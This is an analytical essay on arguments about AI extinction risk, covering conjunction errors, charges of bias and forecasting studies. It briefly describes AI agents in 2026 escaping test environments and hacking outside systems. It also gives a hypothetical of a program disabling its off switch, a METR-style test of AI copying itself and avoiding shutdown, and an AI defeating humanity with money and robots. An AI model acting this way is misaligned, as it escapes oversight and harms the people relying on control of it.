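People can also commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge stories about safety. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says there is no need to fear a war fought with nanotechnology, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until there is a shield against every accidental or malicious use, and keep this up indefinitely. Each detail makes the plan sound more thorough, but the plan fails if any part of it does. If a plan had five such parts, each with an independent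 90% chance of working, it would have a 59% chance of success. A list of reasons for optimism is therefore far more reassuring if any one of them could prevent disaster alone than if all of them must hold.

### The 2.6% estimate

A dispute over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought these arguments together. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five things that might save humanity and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Several concern alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Harms replied to each of the five.

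| What might save humanity | Bulldog's probability | An objection from Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | This includes a global ban, which the book recommends |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | Current models look friendly mainly because they are weak |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | Most of the methods listed belong to the previous stage |
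| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | Too many things have to go right |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | It could use money, human allies and robots |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives the chance of catastrophe:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog considers a risk of this size insanely high and encourages readers to work on alignment. He anticipated the charge of multiple-stage reasoning and replied that he had made each stage conditional on the failure of the others, and that people make errors in both directions. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who passes three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas misaligned AI could still fail to kill everyone.

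Harms's general complaint, that saying "conditional" doesn't guarantee that one has updated, is fair but hard to act on. His more specific objection is that several of the methods listed for the third stage, such as rewarding good behaviour in many different environments, are forms of the training that has already failed by that point. If ordinary training doesn't work, a person should have less confidence in more of it. As an illustration, lowering this stage's probability from 70% to 40% doubles the estimate to 5.2%.

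On the fourth stage, Harms uses the method he criticizes. He lists five requirements: the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes the Bulldog's remark that five events with an 80% chance each will all occur only about a third of the time. Replacing 60% with 33%, along with the change to the third stage, brings the estimate to 8.7%. A third may be too low, because these requirements are also connected. A disaster frightening enough to unite the world's governments would probably also persuade them to keep a ban in place.

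Events in 2026 provide a modest test of this stage. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents hacked outside systems. That response falls far short of a worldwide shutdown, but the Bulldog had a worse incident in mind, such as an AI committing murder, so his 60% estimate could still hold.

The two writers are also partly estimating different things. The book's title makes a conditional claim about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, and Harms objects to counting the chance of a ban as a reason to doubt it. Leaving out the first and fourth stages, where people never build superintelligence or shut it down, the Bulldog's own numbers give

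0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 7%

This is still far below Harms's estimate, mostly because the two disagree about whether training can make AI safe, which Harms calls their least tractable disagreement. He would replace the five stages with two: whether people build superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. Using two stages leaves less room for errors to multiply, but it would also have hidden the overlap between the Bulldog's second and third stages, which Harms could see only because the Bulldog had listed them separately.

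### Disputing a single step

A charge of conjunction error, or of multiple-stage reasoning, is useful when the critic names a step and disputes its probability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) comes close to doing this. It argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal favours seeking power, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. In Carlsmith's scheme, this mainly affects the fourth step. Cutting that step from 65% to 10% would reduce the total from 5.1% to 0.8%. However, a weak defence doesn't prove a claim false, so concerned writers can still argue that 10% is too low.

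Steve Newman made a similarly specific criticism of AI 2027. Its forecasters estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years at the normal pace of research, but roughly a year with AI's help. Newman argued that this would require every part of the research to speed up. If a twentieth of the work couldn't go any faster, the research would still take at least five years. AI Futures Project endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's reply, which argued that an AI better than the best human researchers would leave no tasks that only people could do. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments might be a bottleneck, so both sides knew they had to estimate how much it would slow research.

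The group has also bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI will reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. It has asked skeptics to make conditional bets on what will happen if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly in 2027 or 2028. Such bets would show how likely the bettors think a single step is, given the ones before it. This wouldn't work for the last step, because nobody could collect the winnings.

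## When a charge of bias counts as evidence

A reader who doubts one step of an argument about AI can examine that step. Few readers can examine every step, so most also have to decide which experts to believe. It then matters whether the experts are biased, both those who warn of danger and those who say not to worry.

### A claim and the person who makes it

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

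A common form of the fallacy is Bulverism, which Alexander says he hates but admits he came close to when he dismissed Neom. C. S. Lewis named it in a 1940s essay after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone if he can explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis advised checking the claim itself. For example, we can find out whether a man's belief that he has a large bank balance is wishful thinking by checking the arithmetic.

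This advice assumes that the accounts are available. A friend considering lending the man money may have only the man's word to go on, and then the fact that he always exaggerates is relevant. Discounting the man's word leaves the friend knowing about as little as before the man spoke, and doesn't show that the man is poor.

An essay in Discover is stricter, arguing that only psychologists have a reason to care about other people's biases, because a claim can be true even if everyone you have met who believes it is an idiot. That is right for someone who can check the facts, but on AI nearly everyone, including most AI researchers, relies on other people for part of the case. A reader can assess a skeptic's argument that AI advances too gradually for a takeover without trusting the skeptic, but has to ask how far to trust his judgment if he says that decades in the field have taught him not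 to worry.

### How much a biased opinion is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much difference a bias should make. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, and then learns that a group of experts dismisses it. Reliable experts would dismiss the risk 90% of the time if it were low, and 30% of the time if it were high. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, so the odds become

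(1 ÷ 9) × (0.30 ÷ 0.90) = 1 ÷ 27

which is a probability of 3.6%. Now suppose the experts have a strong normalcy bias and would dismiss the risk 95% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high. Their dismissal lowers the estimate only to 8.6%.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. The last two rows of the table show a hypothetical case in which experts warn of a high risk, and some are reliable while others are biased towards alarm.

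| What the experts do | Chance of this if the risk is high | Chance of this if the risk is low | Estimate afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable experts dismiss the risk | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Biased experts dismiss the risk | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Reliable experts warn of the risk | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Biased experts warn of the risk | 95% | 80% | 11.7% |

If a concerned writer shows that the experts in the second row are biased, anyone who had trusted them should move from 3.6% back up to 8.6%. This can't raise the estimate above 10%, because a dismissal the experts would make whatever the facts were is worthless as evidence and leaves the estimate at 10%. Similarly, a skeptic who shows that the people giving warnings have watched too much science fiction can lower the estimate from 25% to about 12%. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% must have started lower or used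 an argument about AI.

Experts' reassurance can raise an estimate of risk above its starting point only if they are more likely to dismiss a real danger than an imaginary one. Experts at a company with something to hide might behave this way. If they dismissed a high risk 90% of the time and a low one 80% of the time, their reassurance would raise an estimate of 10% to 11%. But this assumes concealment, which needs its own evidence. Merely being unable to picture a catastrophe wouldn't raise the estimate, because it doesn't make a person more likely to dismiss a real danger than an imaginary one.

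Weak evidence also adds up. If ten of the biased experts in the second row formed their opinions independently, and all ten dismissed the risk, the estimate would fall to about 2%. Showing that each expert is somewhat biased therefore doesn't cancel the evidence from their agreement. But the estimate falls that far only if the opinions are independent, because ten people who took their opinion from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one. The same problem arises when writers concerned about AI risk count the researchers who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, since many of the signatories may have been persuaded by the same few arguments.

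An opinion that goes against a person's bias carries much more weight than one that agrees with it. The biased experts who usually dismiss the risk would warn of it 20% of the time if it were high and 5% of the time if it were low. A warning from one of them raises the estimated probability that the risk is high from 10% to 31%.

These percentages are invented. Nobody knows how often AI researchers would dismiss a real danger, so critics have to show bias in some other way.

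### Grounds for calling someone biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean discounting what someone says by attributing a bias to that person. On his account, a debunker starts from the premise that a thinker is biased about some claim and concludes that there is reason to put less confidence in the thinker's report, not that the claim is false. Most of the difficulty is in supporting the premise, and Ballantyne considers several ways to do so.

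The crudest way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right, that my opponent is just as clever and well informed as I am, and that only a bias can explain the mistake. Anyone who argues like this never has to change their mind. Inferring a bias from an error is more reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming. For example, some members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs taken from space and still think the Earth is flat. Few disputes have evidence that strong, and the one over AI certainly doesn't, because nobody can yet observe a future superintelligence.

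A critic does better to point to something known to distort judgment. In an example Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you attend a contest for young musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances. Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, being Aksel's father may no longer be enough to make him unreliable. So a critic has to look for things that might correct a bias as well as things that might cause it.

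Yampolskiy's remark that some skeptics have stock options is a charge of this kind. It resembles one of Ballantyne's examples of successful debunking, which concerns climate researchers paid by the oil industry. But Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in AI, and some of them have publicly warned that it could kill billions of people. Such an interest evidently doesn't lead everyone to play down the risk, so a critic would need to show how it affects the particular skeptic.

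Another strategy is to argue that one of us must be biased, and that it's the other person. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has more or less admitted to doing this. He wrote that he thinks he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves, and that this helps him discount their disagreement, though he realized he might sound like "a bit of a jerk".

Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that people's views on a topic influence whom they consider biased about it, and that this is partly rational. He defines objectionable biases as systematic departures from an objective standard, much as psychologists do. If you know your weight and the bathroom scales always show three kilos more, you should conclude that the scales are biased. By the same logic, someone whose p(doom) is 20% will think that experts who average 0.1% are biased towards calm, and someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% will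 think that experts who average 20% are biased towards alarm. Each inference may be reasonable for the person who makes it, but it cannot persuade the other side because it depends on the probability they disagree about.

### The bias blind spot

People are also poor judges of their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but not for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than most people, so another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.05 on average and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap.

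The same students readily admitted to faults they could observe. They thought they were at least as likely as their classmates to procrastinate, fear public speaking and underestimate how long a project would take. Pronin and colleagues infer that vanity alone doesn't explain the blind spot. People know when they have missed a deadline, but they can't easily notice a biased judgment because it feels the same as a sound one.

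In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and the researchers asked whether an objective measure would agree with their ratings. Of the 79, 24% thought they had been too generous to themselves, 63% said they had been accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of those who stood by their ratings were presumably right, since plenty of students are more dependable than average, but it's impossible that nearly all of them were.

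In a final experiment, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and one student in each pair received a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. On a seven-point scale, the students in these pairs rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion at 4.30 on average and on their own at 3.57. Most of this difference came from the students with high scores, who thought their partners were making excuses.

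These samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the surveys and the experiment on traits with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The researchers published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants again rated themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology. Unlike the original students, they also said they had fewer of the visible faults than others, but that gap was smaller. Intelligence may not help much, since an earlier study the researchers mention found no link between cognitive ability and the blind spot.

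The blind spot depends on whom people compare themselves with. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) reports experiments in which people considered themselves much less biased than an acquaintance they disliked, but no less biased than one they liked. Democrats and Republicans thought they were somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. If people in the dispute over AI behave the same way, each camp will accuse the other of bias whether or not the accusation is true, so the accusation alone is hardly evidence of bias.

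Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small plane at high altitude. A pilot who is short of oxygen reasons badly but feels fine. Rechecking a fuel calculation won't help, because the same impaired brain does the checking. The pilot needs an instrument that detects oxygen. Ballantyne describes two scientists who planned to spend an hour in a low-pressure chamber to study this effect. They turned blue and could hardly stand, but when onlookers let the air back in, one of the scientists wrote an indignant note about the "bastard" who had turned the tap.

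There is no instrument for detecting bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, but this can backfire, because people who struggle to think of objections may conclude that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that people can debunk their opponents less often than they would like, and should hold many of their controversial opinions less confidently. If one writer puts the risk from AI at 50%, a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, and neither can show that the other is biased, both have some reason to doubt their own figure, though philosophers disagree about how far each should move.

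### Two hundred biases to choose from

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, report that researchers have identified more than 200 biases in human behaviour, so someone who wants to accuse an opponent of bias has many to choose from. Some of these biases have several names, nobody knows how most of them are related, and there is no comprehensive scientific classification.

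A list this long will nearly always contain something that fits. Suppose that a critic could plausibly pin each of 200 biases on a given person only 2% of the time, and that the biases are independent. The chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A critic is almost as likely to find a bias that matches a person's opinion when the opinion is sound as when it isn't. The biases on the real list overlap, which lowers the figure, but a critic who can interpret them loosely will do better than 2%.

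Many cognitive biases, like the availability heuristic, can explain opposite opinions. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that repeated headlines about extinction could convince people that the danger is real, while a company's repeated assurances could convince them that its products are safe. Neglecting how often similar projects have succeeded could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the difficulty of building safe AI. These effects are plausible, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test which of them occur. Until somebody runs those experiments, biases like these are compatible with any opinion of AI.

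Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter ends with a warning that every true idea that makes you uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". He thought critics should start with any factual errors, and that if there are none, the person's psychology hardly matters. For example, finding out how often asteroids hit the Earth requires studying astronomy, whether or not a novel about an asteroid strike is a symptom of its author's fear of technology.

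He also thought that learning about biases could make people worse at reasoning. In a study by Taber and Lodge, students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and the politically knowledgeable students did this more because they could think of more objections. Studying cognitive biases gives a person more objections to use. If they use them only against arguments they dislike, they will change their mind more slowly than someone who has never heard of a cognitive bias.

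Yudkowsky nevertheless considered such charges harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, because a critic who alleges the conjunction fallacy will naturally go on to list the details that make a story improbable. This is true of the conjunction fallacy and of scope insensitivity, where one can compare the numbers, but much less true of normalcy bias, because someone who alleges it hasn't identified any particular claim that could be checked.

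### A bias that depends on what one already feels

People who use the affect heuristic judge risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling, so they will think AI safe if they like it and dangerous if they dislike it. In the study by Finucane and colleagues that Yudkowsky describes, the effect ran in both directions, and people who heard that a technology was less useful also came to think it riskier. Knowing that people use this heuristic therefore doesn't tell us whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger unless we also know how they feel about AI.

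However, the heuristic predicts that people will judge riskier things to be less beneficial. Ganzach's study of financial analysts, also in Yudkowsky's chapter, shows how to use this prediction as a test. When the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they expected the ones they liked to be both safer and more profitable. When they judged familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts.

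The affect heuristic could explain the views of an enthusiast who expects enormous benefits from AI and no danger, or a critic who thinks AI is both useless and deadly. It is a poor explanation for many concerned writers, who expect AI to be extremely useful if people can control it and catastrophic if they can't, and equally poor for skeptics like Newport, who doubts that companies will build anything powerful enough to bring such benefits or cause a catastrophe. The concerned writers and the skeptics disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and greater capability raises both the benefits and the risks.

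### Keeping only the biases that replicate

In 2018, an AI safety researcher drafting a research agenda on AI and human survival included an overview of biases that might distort people's assessment of the risk, and tried to avoid the problem of the long list. Many experiments on cognitive bias had failed when other psychologists repeated them, so the overview covered only biases that had reproduced well and were obviously relevant. A prospective coauthor worried that academic AI researchers wouldn't know enough cognitive science to follow it, and the overview stayed unpublished until after the extinction statement of 2023.

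The list of biases included the illusion of control, the tendency to expect more personal success than the odds justify, and the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things we encounter often. A developer who works with an AI system every day might grow fond of it and trust it too much.

The overview supports the illusion of control with a combined analysis of 53 experiments, and the mere-exposure effect with another of 208 experiments. Both analyses date from before 2000. An average of old experiments comes out too high if researchers don't publish their failures, so it can't replace repeating the experiments. The large repetition of the blind spot surveys is better evidence for that bias than an average of older studies would be.

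Even a bias that replicates perfectly may not always push beliefs about risk in the same direction. The overview also lists escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, and suggests that it could keep a development team attached to an unsafe design. The same tendency could also keep a safety researcher attached to a theory of catastrophe they have spent ten years on. The overview leaves out cases like the second because its author chose to focus on underestimated risks. That is reasonable for a research agenda on human survival, but a skeptic could assemble an equally well-tested list of reasons why people worry too much.

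### Ng on the motives of the alarmed

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who considers extinction by AI closer to science fiction than to science, accuses concerned writers of much the same commitment bias. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he asks why people who know a lot about AI worry about dangers he considers unrealistic. He says he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

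Most of the letter is about incentives. AI companies may want governments to burden their competitors with regulation. Entrepreneurs can impress investors by hinting that their technology is powerful enough to destroy the world. Others can present themselves as saviours, or sell services that help companies comply with new safety laws.

These incentives might lead people to say things they don't believe, which would be dishonesty rather than a cognitive bias. The difference may not matter to a listener deciding how much to trust a warning, since a warning given for money is weak evidence either way. But the incentives complicate the point about people who speak against their own interest. A warning from an AI executive should carry extra weight if Yampolskiy is right that stock options encourage researchers to dismiss the danger, but less if Ng is right that fear attracts investors. Both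 may be right about different executives.

The need to be consistent could explain why someone sticks to an alarming view, but not why they adopted it. It also applies to skeptics, who have made public statements too. And people may have grown more alarmed over several years because AI became much more capable. One could separate these explanations by comparing researchers who gave early public warnings with others who held the same opinion privately. If only the first group grew more alarmed, that would support Ng's explanation.

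Ng's argument doesn't depend on any of this. He writes that the motives behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess", and that in policy arguments he prefers to discuss a decision's effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He also says that his own sympathies are with open source and the AI community. In his letter, he suggests reasons why some warnings might deserve less trust, but he doesn't identify which ones.

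### A former believer's diagnosis

People sometimes accuse themselves of bias. A mathematician and computer scientist who had considered working on AI safety later wrote that most of their belief in AI risk had come from biased thinking. Yudkowsky had earlier described the opposite bias, in which his good feeling about AI kept him from seeing the danger.

The former believer first blames language. The phrase "self-driving car" suggests something clever that means well and can make mistakes, like a taxi driver. "Pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows rules its manufacturer wrote, and that fails clumsily when those rules don't cover a situation. After rewording claims about AI in this way, the former believer no longer found any argument for AI risk convincing.

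Restating an argument in plain terms is a useful exercise because anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't always weaken the argument. For example, some argue that a system might prevent its own shutdown. Put plainly, a program ranks actions by their estimated chance of completing a task, and disabling the off switch ranks higher than leaving it alone. This version doesn't liken the program to a person, and the argument is as strong or as weak as it was before.

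The writer also suspects motivated reasoning, because mathematics and computing already offered good pay, respect and enjoyable work, and lacked only the cosmic significance that a career in saving humanity would supply. Gowers, also a mathematician, remembered being reluctant to study AI risk because of the responsibilities it might bring. The same enormous stakes attracted one and put off the other, so a critic can't infer from the stakes alone which way a person's wishes will bias them.

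The remaining charge is anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen a low number and 45% among those who had seen 65. The former believer points out that people write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but write probabilities as percentages. A chance of 0.0000001% looks absurdly small, so people may never consider the much smaller probabilities that could offset an enormous number of lives.

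That may well happen, but it doesn't show what the right probability is. The writer thinks there is a good case that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, and mentions a rough draft defending this figure. Discovering that an anchor has influenced an estimate is a reason to be less sure of it, but adopting a figure as small as 10⁻⁵⁰ requires a separate argument. Readers of the confession seem to have noticed this, because several asked to see the arguments about AI itself.

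Confessions like this one are in one respect more credible than accusations, since the writer gains nothing by sounding foolish. But introspection is unreliable even when it is unflattering, and people find bias more easily in opinions they have already abandoned. Yudkowsky and the former believer each found a bias behind their old view but not their new one.

### What would make a charge useful

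Yudkowsky's chapter includes an example of a successful charge of bias, a study in which physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. For the patients they were most confident had pneumonia, their estimates averaged 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

This charge has a definite direction, which is that the doctors' high estimates were too high, and the charge would have been wrong if most of those patients had been ill. It also rests on evidence about these doctors, not on a general human tendency, and it leads to a corrected estimate. A patient who hears "88%" from one of them should put the chance below 20%, and can then have an X-ray.

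Charges of bias over AI seldom have all of these features. PauseAI attributes doubt about AI risk to normalcy bias, which has a clear direction, but it doesn't measure the bias in doubters or estimate how far it has lowered their p(doom). When skeptics blame science fiction, the direction isn't fixed, since films may also reassure people. Ozy Brennan comes closer by cutting the extinction estimates of people who work in AI safety to about 1%, partly to allow for groupthink. Others can dispute this corrected estimate, although the size of the correction is a guess.

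A critic could do better by predicting the direction of the bias before looking at the evidence, for example that skeptics will be surprised by rapid progress more often than concerned writers are. The critic would then need a record of forecasts from both camps. If events that a skeptic had called 1% likely happened 10% of the time, a listener would have reason to treat that skeptic's next 1% forecast as roughly 10%. This correction would be most reliable for forecasts of the same kind, such as when AI will pass a certain test. Applying it to the skeptic's p(doom) would require assuming that people who misjudge the speed of progress also misjudge the danger.

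## What studies and forecasting records show about the two camps

To check whether one camp is biased, a critic needs forecasts from both camps and a record of how they turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has been collecting such forecasts since 2022. It has also asked people who disagree about AI to debate for weeks or months, to see whether they would change each other's minds.

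### The tournament of 2022

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded long-range forecasters for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

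Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median estimates from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

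Neither the experts nor the superforecasters quite match either camp. The experts' estimate of 3% is well below the 10% or more that many concerned writers give. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at less than half a percent, yet they gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. People who were insensitive to scope would be unlikely to prioritize a risk they considered so small.

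The discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling, they say, if participants were seeking support for what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

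The institute could measure how much people overestimated others' worry because it knew what the others had said. But someone can misjudge their colleagues' worry and still be right about AI. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because a person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Skeptics could take this as a sign that better judges worry less, but superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

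The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Former participants also blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of them anonymous, and forgetting the question by the time the replies came.

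People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. The influence of films about robots can't easily explain that pattern. It could come from a general sense that the world is fragile, or from a well-founded belief that governments handle new dangers badly.

The groups disagreed partly about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply by 2070.

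| Estimate of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier medians because it includes only people who answered the later survey. Agreeing on when powerful AI would arrive reduced the gap by about a third, and allowing another century for a catastrophe to occur removed most of the rest. This suggests the groups differed more over how soon a catastrophe would happen than over whether AI could cause one.

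### Eight weeks of argument

In July 2023 Scott Alexander objected that many of the tournament's participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, split among AI and a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute had already run a second study, on AI alone, that April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

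The study recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were AI experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. The 11 skeptical ones were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

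| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

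Even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates wasn't all due to the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4's release.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that people had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this explanation, because both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. PauseAI's charitable guess that doubters haven't seen the same information does not fit these skeptics. They spent more than twice as long on the project as the people trying to convince them, and their estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

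This does not rule out widespread ignorance among the general public. The study was also small, and choosing people who disagreed strongly may have left out those who were easiest to persuade. People are stubborn about subjects other than AI, too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

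The absurdity heuristic also explains these skeptics poorly. They gave a 90% chance that machines will outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking, and several considered their own low risk estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". LeCun, by contrast, has no concerns about extinction, so results from these skeptics may not apply to him.

### The search for a decisive forecast

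Another explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, some event before 2030 should bring them closer together. Participants proposed many questions about such events and estimated how each answer would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair, one from each camp, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or about 5%.

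This sounds as if nothing could change anyone's mind, but a small average change is partly a matter of arithmetic. In one of the report's examples, a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a question will turn out a certain way. That result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the opposite result would raise it to 29.7%. The average is

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

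Someone who puts the risk at 25% today should expect their 2030 estimate to be 25% on average, since anyone who expected to be more worried by then should be more worried already. Their actual estimate in 2030 could still be far from 25%. In a companion example, a skeptic starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% or fall to 0.41%. Two people can expect to keep disagreeing even if both are entirely willing to learn.

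The camps mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from the progress of alignment research, and skeptics from new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group would have learned much from economic growth or most measures of AI capability. Skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. This was at least a step towards such a demonstration, though hacking alone wouldn't meet the three conditions in the METR question.

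Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of view would signal surprising news. Relying on peers in this way is sensible, but it means that members of a camp don't form their opinions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Slow change or a cleverer species

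The remaining explanations had more support. The groups had different expectations for the distant future, which rested on different views of the world. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

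Each side could easily call the other's starting point a bias. A concerned writer might see normalcy bias in the expectation of slow change, and a skeptic might see a conjunction error in trusting a long chain of reasoning. But both starting points are based on real experience, since most years resemble the year before and humans have exterminated many other species. It is hard to decide which set of past cases AI belongs to. No rule of probability determines the choice, so these participants had not broken any standard that both groups accepted.

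### One in fifty or one in thirty million

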